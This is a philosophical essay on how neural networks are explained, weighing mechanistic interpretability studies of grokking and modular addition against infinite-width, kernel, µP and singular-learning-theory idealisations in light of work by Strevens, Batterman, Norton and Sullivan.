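Kästner and Crook recommend the methods biologists use on organisms, in which researchers break an ability down into simpler functions, find the parts that carry them out, and rebuild the ability from those parts. Chris Olah and colleagues did this for curve detection, which involves about 50,000 weights in five layers of the image network InceptionV1. They found that early units detect short lines and later units combine these into curves. To check whether the later units merely recognised particular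 curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves, and the units responded whatever the curves' colour or filling. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because the copy would probably have behaved differently if the account had been wrong.

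### A network that adds on a clock face

The best-known mechanistic explanation of a whole network concerns addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 on this clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

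Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by using trigonometry:

1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.

2. The attention layer and the ReLU units combine the points for a and b, using the identities

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

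 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The last set of weights gives each possible answer c the score

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these scores for the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The score is highest when c is the correct sum, because cos(0) = 1. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, since a wrong answer could score as high as cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

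Several measurements fit this account. The trigonometric formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and the ten signals that the last weights compute from the ReLU units match the predicted sines and cosines to between 93% and 98%. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the answers depend counterfactually on the five frequencies. When the researchers removed those frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others instead, its performance improved slightly. Replacing the network's scores with the fitted formula also reduced the test loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

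The algorithm also helped to explain the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training, once using only the five frequencies and once using everything else. Both measures changed steadily well before the test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the answers to the training examples, then gradually built the trigonometric algorithm alongside them. The jump came when weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network didn't grok.

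### Later work on the same task

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add in a different way, which they called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm above. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the difference, a clock network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, while a pizza network simply adds the points together. The midpoint between the two points lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, and the ReLU units then double this angle. This gives each answer the score

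|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is close to zero when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the network then has to rely on other frequencies.

The two algorithms are harder to tell apart than this description suggests. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the pizza formula, and vice versa. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is higher, but the wrong formula can clearly fit well too. A better test is whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b, as it should in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

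At a coarser level, the clock and pizza algorithms may be the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, a unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to numbers about 4 away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. In both pizza and clock networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups pick out one.

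Other researchers have found the trigonometric method in a different architecture, a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another (*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, 2025). The predicted sines and cosines fitted that network's activity with errors below 1% for the best-fitting frequencies.

None of these findings explains why training produces sines and cosines. Tracing signals through the finished network can't show why, because training has already set the weights. In mid-2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows* still described a precise explanation as an open problem, and offered one for a simplified network with squared units. In one test, the network had to add numbers represented by a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and it learned the waves in separate steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes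 that each unit settles on a single frequency through a kind of lottery, in which its random starting weights favour some frequencies.

Researchers who trace causes and those who use solvable models are therefore partly trying to explain different facts. Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to serve as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. The work on clock arithmetic was divided roughly this way. Researchers discovered the algorithm by inspecting networks, and theorists then used simplified models to work out why training leads to it.

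### How much the mechanism relies on idealisation

The trigonometric explanation is itself slightly inaccurate, because the network's waves are not perfect sines and cosines. The improvement in test loss shows that the formula adds more accurately than the network does. The formula is an idealisation, although a much milder one than infinite width.

Infinite width comes in when researchers try to complete the explanation. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the ReLU units and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for pizza networks that add modulo 59. They found that each unit shifts the incoming wave by its own angle φ, and that its output weights shift the outgoing wave by almost exactly 2φ. With s = w(a + b)/2, and leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b,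 one unit adds to the score of answer c an amount proportional to

max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

If there were infinitely many units, with angles spread evenly around the circle, their sum would become an integral. Substituting u = s + φ takes the dependence on a, b and c outside the integral, which leaves the integral of cos u · cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2. This equals 2/3, so the total is

(2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

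This is the score the algorithm needs. A finite network only approximates it, in the way that a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. For a + b = c = 0, evenly spaced units give the following totals:

| Number of units | Total |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.785 |
| 16 | 0.693 |
| 32 | 0.673 |
| Infinitely many | 0.667 |

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the angles for one frequency were about 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies roughly 116 units. The angles were unevenly spaced, so the researchers used the actual weights to calculate an upper limit on the error. They could guarantee an error of less than 100% without running the network on every input. This guarantee is weak, but it applies to a particular finite network, which is true of few infinite-width theorems.

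*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result about ReLU networks whose weights are sine waves with random shifts. The probability that such a network adds correctly approaches 1 as its width grows without bound. On its own, this theorem does not give the width the network needs.

These cases are a problem for anyone who uses the ontic condition to rule out idealised models. Read strictly, the condition also rules out the trigonometric explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as evidence that networks can learn genuine algorithms. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness is more lenient, because it requires only that the steps closely match. But if a close match is enough, an idealised model can't fail just because it is idealised. Whether it fails depends on how closely it matches the network.

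Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a version of this point. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. The difference between the clock and pizza algorithms matters at one scale, but not at the coarser scale where both resemble the Chinese remainder theorem. A defender of solvable models can likewise argue that a theory of the average loss may be accurate about the loss even if it is wrong about every individual weight.

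The ontic condition also excludes an account that seems to explain a great deal. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that grokking is a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises. The generalising part is more efficient, in that it produces equally strong scores with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this as a non-ontic explanation because it relies on a hypothetical measure of efficiency. Yet, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the account correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", a network improves late but only partly. An account that correctly predicts the effects of changes in training has a good claim to explain grokking, even if no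 one could find efficiency as a component of the network.

### Whether large networks come apart

The demand for mechanisms also faces a practical objection. Rabiza doubts that researchers can always decompose large networks into parts with separate functions. He argues that each component's behaviour often depends on so many others that the interactions become unmanageable. He also argues that success with toy models doesn't guarantee success with a network like GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights in 96 layers.

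Kästner and Crook would reply that the parts don't have to be single units. The curve detector is a circuit spread over five layers, and nobody could have identified it from the architecture alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. They describe it as a conjecture, and they think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it. They also accept that a network may rely on memorised answers or a collection of unreliable shortcuts.

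If Rabiza is right, people who accept only mechanistic explanations would have to conclude that humans cannot explain some behaviour of large networks. This would not make idealised models any better at explaining it. Rabiza himself concludes that researchers should look for topological explanations, which also need evidence of dependence.

His remark about toy models applies to both sides. A one-layer transformer that does clock arithmetic is a real network, so an explanation of how it adds describes something that exists. But researchers who use it to draw conclusions about large language models are treating it as a simplified model of them, and need evidence that the resemblance holds.

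### Link uncertainty

The second form of scepticism rests on this need for evidence and draws on an idea from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She introduces it with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which can be run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin moves merely because it is in the minority.

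Sullivan argues that the model at first explained only how segregation could arise from individual preferences, not why real cities are segregated. Many years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences do affect where people move. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though it would have behaved in the same way. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

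Sullivan's main subject is neural networks as models of the world. She compares a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The two are equally opaque, but doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The other network's predictions partly reflected grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, so they were poor evidence for the researchers' theory about prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, not opacity.

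Applying her idea to simplified models of networks extends her argument, because the network is now the target rather than the model. The extension is natural, since a linear network is related to a real one much as Schelling's board is related to a city. Nobody can rerun a city's history with different preferences, but researchers can retrain a small network with different starting weights or data as often as they like, so they have less excuse for leaving the link untested.

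On this view, the linear network shows how learning in stages could arise. Researchers would have to retrain a given real network and test the model's predictions on it to show that learning in stages does arise this way there. Saxe and colleagues successfully transferred their starting weights to nonlinear networks, which supports part of the link between linear and nonlinear networks. But that result concerns how fast signals travel, not the order in which a network learns patterns.

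Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar complaint about deep learning theory in general. He describes a "transfer gap" in which theorists prove results in idealised limits but rarely say what anyone should observe in a modern network, so no experiment can refute them. His examples of idealised theory include Saxe and colleagues' 2013 paper. The charge is a little unfair to that paper, which compared its formula with a nonlinear network, but it fits theorems that state consequences only for infinitely wide networks.

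His remedy is to keep the idealised models but derive a "signature" from each idea, a pattern that real networks should show if the idea is right, and test for it. Theorists should vary the factors that the idea implies will strengthen or weaken the pattern, as well as one that should make no difference. For the kernel regime, the signature is that a real network's predictions early in training should stay close to those of its linear approximation. The agreement should improve with width and fade as the features start to move. Diaz-Rodriguez credits Lee and colleagues (2019) with running this test on several kinds of image-recognition network. The test links the kernel model to early training and shows where that link fails.

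A signature can still mislead if a different mechanism would produce it too. For example, a pizza network also produces an 81% fit to the clock formula, which could be mistaken for a signature of the clock algorithm. Diaz-Rodriguez therefore wants experiments that rule out competing explanations.

### A critic's review and his second thoughts

In April 2026 a researcher who writes as LawrenceC reviewed Simon and colleagues' case for learning mechanics in *Quick paper review*. He thought they had shown that some theory would exist, but not that it would be broad or useful. In his view, theorists had mostly used learning mechanics to account for facts already known. He accepted one exception, the rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as a network grows, but noted that engineers could also find such rules by experiment or with toy models. Engineers had told him that academic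 theories of this kind were not useful for large language models.

LawrenceC also objected that learning mechanics is less ambitious than mechanistic interpretability. It concerns the average course of training, so it can't reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned or help anyone audit that network. By his standard, even a successful learning mechanics would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

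A few days later, LawrenceC partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the kernel regime, which he considered beautiful but wrong about how networks learn. He now gave more weight to the mean-field limit, in which features change. He had also thought of the maximal update parameterisation, the source of those rules for adjusting settings, as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. On rereading the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier Google Brain studies of how signals travel through networks with random weights. Those studies already contained special cases of one of Yang's main theorems. He concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that were confirmed in practice.

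A theory's history doesn't affect whether it is true, but the confirmed predictions reduce link uncertainty. They are good evidence that the theory correctly describes how the sizes of signals and updates change with width, but much weaker evidence about other matters. One reader replied that the method only finds the settings that keep signals at a stable size, and LawrenceC agreed that it has little direct bearing on AI safety. He still considers it far from established that any theory explains why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

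Feature learning can also be modelled without the mean-field limit. Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida start from a different limit and treat feature learning as a correction for finite width. Both approaches allow features to change, so the fact that real networks learn features can't show which describes them better. To find out, researchers would need to test a prediction on which the two approaches disagree.

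Simon and colleagues' comparison with physics and biology answers part of LawrenceC's complaint about ambition. A theory of average training behaviour can explain why the loss falls in stages without identifying any network's algorithm, just as a theory of gas pressure doesn't need the path of each molecule. Conversely, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that detailed, low-level explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones.

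The comparison doesn't help when someone uses the average theory to explain what one particular network can do. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies of large language models doing arithmetic, which found features similar to those of the clock-arithmetic networks. Its theory covers a two-layer network with squared units, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that the language models acquired these features in the same way.

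## How a model that is false of every network could explain one

No one has trained an infinitely wide network, so if a theory of infinite width explains something about a real network, it does so even though its main assumption is false. Philosophers, working mostly on physics and biology, have given three main answers to how this could happen. The answers differ on what the false assumption contributes, and therefore on what would justify making it.

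### False assumptions that mark what makes no difference

Michael Strevens thinks that a false assumption can be an indirect way of stating a truth. A physicist who calculates a cannonball's path with zero air resistance knows that air exists. In Strevens's view, the physicist uses the zero to tell other physicists that air resistance makes no difference to the fact being explained, which is the ball's approximate path. Strevens adds in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* that scientists prefer zero and infinity for this purpose because other false values could look like mistakes.

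The same idealisation can therefore be acceptable for one fact and not for another. A model that treats light as rays predicts that a rainbow has a sharp upper edge and fades below it. It doesn't predict the faint extra bands that sometimes appear underneath, because they come from interference between waves, which the model leaves out.

Some factors can't be removed from a model by setting a single number to zero. One example is genetic drift, the chance element in which genes pass to the next generation. Biologists remove it by assuming an infinite population. Suppose each member of the next generation independently has a 60% chance of carrying some variant. The share of carriers will typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, and by about 1.5 points in a population of 1,000. As the population grows without limit, the difference shrinks to zero. Using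 a model without drift, biologists explain that the gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists where malaria is common because a single copy protects against malaria.

Strevens points out that a population that really was infinite would ruin this model. If infinitely many organisms carry the variant and infinitely many don't, there is no fact about what share of them carry it. Lining up carriers and non-carriers alternately gives one half, but taking two carriers for every non-carrier gives two thirds. He proposes that biologists are really doing something else:

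1. For each finite population size, they describe how the shares change, without mentioning the size.
2. They choose a way of measuring how similar two such descriptions are.
3. They find the description that the others approach as the size grows, and use it as the idealised model.

By convention they say that the model describes an infinite population, although nothing in it is infinite.

The kernel equation fits this procedure well. It describes how the errors on the training examples change, and it has no term for the number of units. If Strevens is right, theorists who use it to explain a real network are claiming that the network's exact width makes no difference to the fact they are explaining. Researchers can test this claim by training networks of several widths and checking whether the fact changes.

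### Minimal models and universality

In 2014 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice proposed that some models explain without resembling their targets. Their main example is a model of a fluid in which point particles move in one of six directions along a hexagonal grid. When particles meet with zero total momentum, they turn by 60 degrees. Averaged over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as that of a real liquid, even though no liquid is made of points on a grid.

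Batterman and Rice call this a minimal model. They hold that it explains because of a separate demonstration that most of a fluid's details are irrelevant to how it flows. The demonstration uses renormalisation, a technique that replaces groups of neighbouring parts with their average and then repeats the step on the result. Systems that start out different can end up the same, and physicists then place them in one universality class. For fluids, the features that matter are that parts interact only locally, quantities such as momentum are conserved, and the system has certain symmetries. The demonstration is meant to explain why these features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share these features.

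Marc Lange, whose work on the Königsberg bridges also concerned the direction of explanation, replied in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015) with three objections:

1. The grid and the water belong to the same class. If this lets the grid explain the water, it should also let the water explain the grid, but scientists never explain a simple model's behaviour by pointing to a messy real system.
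2. Belonging to the class is itself a feature that the model and the water share, so the account relies on common features after all.
3. An explanation doesn't have to answer every question it raises. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange mistakes what they want to explain. They want to explain why many different systems behave alike. The grid isn't supposed to explain any particular body of water, so the question of which explains which doesn't arise. McKenna adds that the three questions need answers because, without the demonstration, the match between grid and water might be a coincidence.

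This defence answers the first objection but limits what a minimal model can explain. The model becomes part of an explanation of a pattern across networks, and it can't explain anything about a particular network until somebody shows that the network belongs to the class. The defence also only partly answers Lange's second objection. Local interaction, conservation and symmetry are real features of water, so an explanation that depends on them nearly fits Strevens's view that the model must be right about whatever makes a difference. Povich, who also criticised Lange's account of the bridges, argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) that renormalisation can't answer the three questions by itself.

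Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues against the idea that a model's true parts can be separated from its false ones. His biological example is the eider, an Arctic sea duck that dives for mussels. Eiders dive most at the start and end of a tidal cycle, when strong currents make diving least profitable. A model that adds up the energy gained and spent over the 372-minute cycle shows that this is the best strategy once digestion is taken into account. But models of this kind typically assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions distort natural selection, which is supposed to cause the ducks' behaviour. The mathematics doesn't work without them, so nobody can discard them and keep the accurate part.

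Rice's solution is that such a model can still give correct answers about what would happen if, say, digestion took longer. Scientists may rely on these answers if the model and the real system belong to the same universality class. He allows a class to contain just one model and one real system. This seems too generous, since calling two systems a class of their own means little more than that they behave alike. To justify the model, scientists need an independent reason to expect the two to keep behaving alike when conditions change.

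Simon and colleagues give examples of different neural network designs that end up alike. This is the kind of pattern Batterman and Rice want explained, and the examples don't yet explain it. There is a proof, though, that one detail is irrelevant. Atanasov and colleagues note that theorists usually draw the starting weights from a bell curve, but that any reasonably well-behaved distribution with the same mean and variance gives the same infinite-width limit. This follows from the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent random numbers approach a bell curve whatever the numbers' own distribution. The proof shows why the shape of the distribution doesn't matter in very wide networks at the start of training, but it doesn't show that width, depth or the data are equally unimportant.

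### Limits that describe no system

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, is more suspicious of infinity. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the real system, and an idealisation as a second system whose properties resemble the real one's. For example, a stone falling through thin air has a speed of roughly gt after a time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This description is an approximation. An imagined stone that falls in a vacuum with a speed of exactly gt is an idealisation.

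Norton uses some simple shapes to show that an approximation can't always be turned into an idealisation. For each one, he looks at how the ratio of surface area to volume changes as the shape grows.

| Shape | What the ratio approaches | What the shape approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends, growing longer | 2 | Infinite cylinder, with ratio 2 |
| Sphere, growing in every direction | 0 | Nothing |
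| Sphere of radius 1, stretched in one direction | 3π/4, or about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder, with ratio 2 |

The growing sphere approaches no limiting shape because the points on an infinite sphere would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no such points exist. The stretched sphere does approach a cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is wrong for every long stretched sphere. A similar problem occurs in physics, where a finite chain of weights joined by springs conserves energy, but an infinite one can start moving by itself.

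Norton concludes that when the infinite system does not exist or has unsuitable properties, the limit is useful only as an approximation to large finite systems. Strevens objects that this reduces the biologists' models to calculating devices, when they treat them as explanations. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, describe the wider debate as being about whether science could do without infinite idealisations. Boiling is the usual example, since a kettle contains finitely many particles but the standard theory allows a sharp transition only in an infinite system.

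The kernel limit of a neural network resembles Norton's stretched sphere. Each weight's movement shrinks to zero in the limit, but the outputs still change to fit the data, which they couldn't do if no weight moved. The kernel equation therefore exactly describes a different kind of system, a linear model with fixed features, and not a network of infinitely many motionless units. It describes large finite networks approximately. The mean-field limit is better behaved, because the distribution of units it tracks can move.

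### Two limits for the same network

A more serious difficulty is that a finite network doesn't determine its infinite-width limit. When Atanasov and colleagues compared the two scalings, both sequences of networks began with the same network of width 64.

Take a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and a scale constant α of 8. By the earlier rough estimate, each weight has to move by about 1/α to fit the data.

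| Width | Movement under kernel scaling | Movement with α fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 6,400 | 1/80 | 1/8 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1/8 |

Assuming infinite width for this network does not specify a model without a rule for what stays the same as the network grows. Physicists face the same choice with gases, where they usually let the number of particles and the volume grow together so that the density stays constant.

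Features move in one limit but not in the other, so taking width to infinity can't be harmless in general. If the fact to be explained depends on feature learning, kernel scaling removes something that makes a difference, and the idealisation fails by Strevens's standard. This happens with a network that learns to add on a clock face, at least in the settings researchers have studied. The limit that holds α fixed keeps the real network's feature movement, so it is the more natural one for the network in the table.

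The kernel limit can still suit other finite networks. If α were 1,000, each weight would move by only about 0.001 at any width. The two limits would then give almost the same answers, and the kernel model would be simpler. The choice between them depends on how far the network's features move and whether that movement affects the fact being explained. Researchers can check how far the features move by comparing the network's kernel before and after training.

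### Finite networks against their kernels

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues made a well-known comparison of infinitely wide and finite networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019). They found an efficient way to calculate the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, convolutional networks being the standard type for images at the time. They used such kernels to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The best kernel classified about 77% correctly, roughly 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite networks, which the researchers trained without aids such as batch normalisation.

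Later in 2019 Zhiyuan Li, Arora and others reached 89% accuracy with a related kernel, roughly matching AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. They averaged over small shifts of the image inside the kernel, added mirror images and preprocessed the photographs with random patches. This shows that a model with fixed features can classify photographs well. It is weak evidence that trained networks work the same way, because the researchers closed the gap by improving the kernel, without showing that it behaves like a network.

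A score at a single dataset size can also hide a difference between a network and its kernel. In 2022 Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran measured how quickly test error falls as training data grow. They found realistic settings in which finite networks improved significantly faster than their kernels. In such settings, no fixed correction to the kernel's accuracy would make it a good substitute for the network.

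Width also has to be large compared with depth. A calculation for a linear network before training shows why. Suppose every layer has n units and random weights, scaled so that the squared length of the signal stays the same on average. In any one network, each layer multiplies this squared length by a random factor whose variance is 2/n. After L layers, the variance of the squared length, relative to a mean of 1, is

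(1 + 2/n)^L − 1

which depends almost entirely on L/n when the network is wide. Its square root gives the typical spread between one random start and another:

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 250% |

In the infinite-width limit the spread is zero. A network with 1,000 units per layer is close to that limit if it has ten layers but far from it if it has a hundred.

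*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida and based on work with Boris Hanin, uses the ratio of depth to width to measure how far a network is from the infinite-width limit. When the ratio is close to zero, the network acts like a kernel model. When it is small but not negligible, Roberts and Yaida calculate corrections in powers of the ratio, and feature learning appears among these corrections. When it reaches about 1, the corrections are as large as the quantities they correct, and the method no longer works. This is close to what Norton recommends, since the theory is about finite networks and includes an estimate of its error. Anyone can also check the ratio for a given network.

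The feature-learning limit has done better in direct comparisons. Atanasov and colleagues widened image networks trained on millions of pictures and transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Under µP, which leads to this limit, the loss curves of sufficiently wide networks began to coincide. Their scores for the right answer on a randomly chosen test item also converged, as did their internal representations. Similar internal representations are better evidence than equal accuracy, because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons.

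The same experiments show that width still matters. A finite network differs from the limit partly because of its random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes this effect. Atanasov and colleagues found that averaging helped, but making a single network wider helped more. Narrow networks therefore also learn something systematically different from the infinite one, so the limit can't explain everything about them.

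### Hyperparameter transfer

The best-known practical use of the feature-learning limit is hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers reuse a small network's settings, such as its learning rate, on a large one. A method called µP adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that a training step changes the signals inside the network by about the same amount at every width. If wide networks all train in nearly the same way, their best settings should also be nearly the same.

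In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tested this on language models. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the training. In 2024 Lucas Lingle tested the method on transformers with up to 10 billion weights. The learning rate transferred in most of the important cases, but he identified a few in which it might not.

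Other results raise doubts about why the method works. Katie Everett and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, using four scaling rules and three training algorithms. They found that settings could transfer under all four rules, and that the standard rule outperformed µP when they chose a suitable learning rate for each layer. Transfer is therefore not unique to µP, although the limit may still explain why µP achieves it.

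Atli Kosson and colleagues (2025) challenge that explanation too. The derivation of µP assumes a particular alignment between the signals entering a layer and the changes in its weights. They found that in practical setups such as language-model training, this assumption holds only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, rather than µP, kept the changes inside the network similar at different widths. In their view, µP acts mainly like a warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the beginning of training.

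If they are right, the infinite-width argument correctly predicts that learning rates transfer but gives the wrong reason for most of the training run. On Strevens's account, the error is that a simple infinite-width derivation that leaves out weight decay treats it as irrelevant, when it is one of the factors that matter most to transfer. The derivation could still explain what happens early in training, or in networks trained without weight decay.

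### Singular learning theory and infinite data

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes a different quantity to infinity. It keeps the network fixed and lets the number of training examples n grow. Like the mean-field derivation for clock arithmetic, it assumes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. Its central quantity is the free energy,

F(n) = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

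where L(w) is the average loss on the training examples with weights w, and φ(w) is how likely those weights were before any data arrived. The free energy is low if many plausible settings of the weights fit the data well. Watanabe proved that for large n

F(n) ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

Here L₀ is the loss at the best weights. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. The integer m makes a smaller correction. In textbook statistical models λ is half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much smaller.

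Two loss functions, each with two weights, a and b, show the difference. In both, the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the lowest possible loss is zero.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of all weights with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The loss a² + b² is low only near a single point, whereas a²b² is low whenever either weight is close to zero, so good weights fill a cross-shaped region. The point where the arms of the cross meet is a singularity, which gives the theory its name. Losses like this arise in networks because a linear network multiplies two weights, and its loss is a²b² when the correct product is zero.

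The formula suggests an explanation of sudden changes in what a network learns. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a λ that is 15 higher. Its lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n, and its higher λ gives it a disadvantage of 15 ln n. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the disadvantage is about 104, so the simpler solution dominates. Above about 14,400 examples, the advantage is larger and the more accurate solution dominates.

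The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes realistic networks. One objection is that the singularity has to be exact. Adding 0.000001(a² + b²) to the second loss above, a²b², would raise λ from 1/2 to 1, and so would any smaller positive multiple of a² + b². Yet with 1,000 examples the added term would hardly affect learning, which would still look as if λ were 1/2. The slightly incorrect singular model would then be a better guide to the real case than the infinite-data limit. In real networks, small disturbances of this kind come from many sources, such as the use of ReLU or sigmoid units to approximate smooth functions.

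The other objection is about the size of networks. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with the number of weights, and networks have very many weights. The essay says that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so it gives two examples where it finds that the theory does fail. In the mean-field theory of clock arithmetic, the main part of the free energy comes from a roughly fixed contribution per hidden unit, not from the neighbourhood of any singularity.

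The second example is approximating a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones, as engineers do in a method called LoRA. The singular theory applies if some of the table's modes have exactly zero strength and a clear gap separates them from the rest. In practice the strengths of most modes fall gradually, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th mode. With an exponent of −0.4, the hundredth mode has 16% of the strength of the first, and the next is only 0.4% weaker. There is no gap, and according to the essay even the overall form of the theory's free energy is wrong.

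Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, raises a related problem for theorems which imply that a Bayesian learner's initial assumptions stop mattering with infinite data. These theorems keep the model fixed while the data grow. In machine learning, labelled data are often scarce and new models are easy to produce, so there may never be enough data for the initial assumptions to become irrelevant. The same worry applies to overparameterised networks. A defender could answer that the relevant quantity is λ, which may be far smaller than the number of weights, but that has to be shown for each network.

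These objections don't undermine the theory's measurements. The essay praises experiments that estimate λ in trained networks. In one, on clock arithmetic, the estimate tracked the complexity of what the network had learned, whether it memorised or generalised. Such measurements can provide evidence about a network even if the theorem doesn't hold for it and the singularity that inspired them plays no part in its behaviour.

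### Evidence that an idealisation explains

Suppose the loss of a network with 1,000 units per layer falls in stages, and a theorist explains this with an infinite-width model whose features change during training. To test whether the false assumption of infinite width is harmless, researchers would retrain the network at widths of 500, 2,000 and 4,000 while holding α fixed. If the stages come at about the same times, width makes little difference to them. If their timing keeps shifting with width, the network is too far from the infinite-width limit for the model to explain them, whatever the theorem guarantees in that limit.

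Stable timing would show only that the false part of the model is harmless. The true part needs separate evidence, which reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Researchers would check whether the network's weights are distributed as the model predicts. They would also change something that matters in the model, such as the size of the starting weights, and see whether the stages move by the predicted amount. The results on weight decay show why they should also vary some things the model leaves out.

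Researchers would also need to compare the model with the kernel limit, which is just as false but implies that features stay fixed during training. If the network's kernel barely changes during training and the kernel equation predicts the stages equally well, feature learning isn't needed to explain them. If the kernel changes a lot and freezing it removes the stages, the kernel model fails to explain them, even if it predicts the final accuracy.

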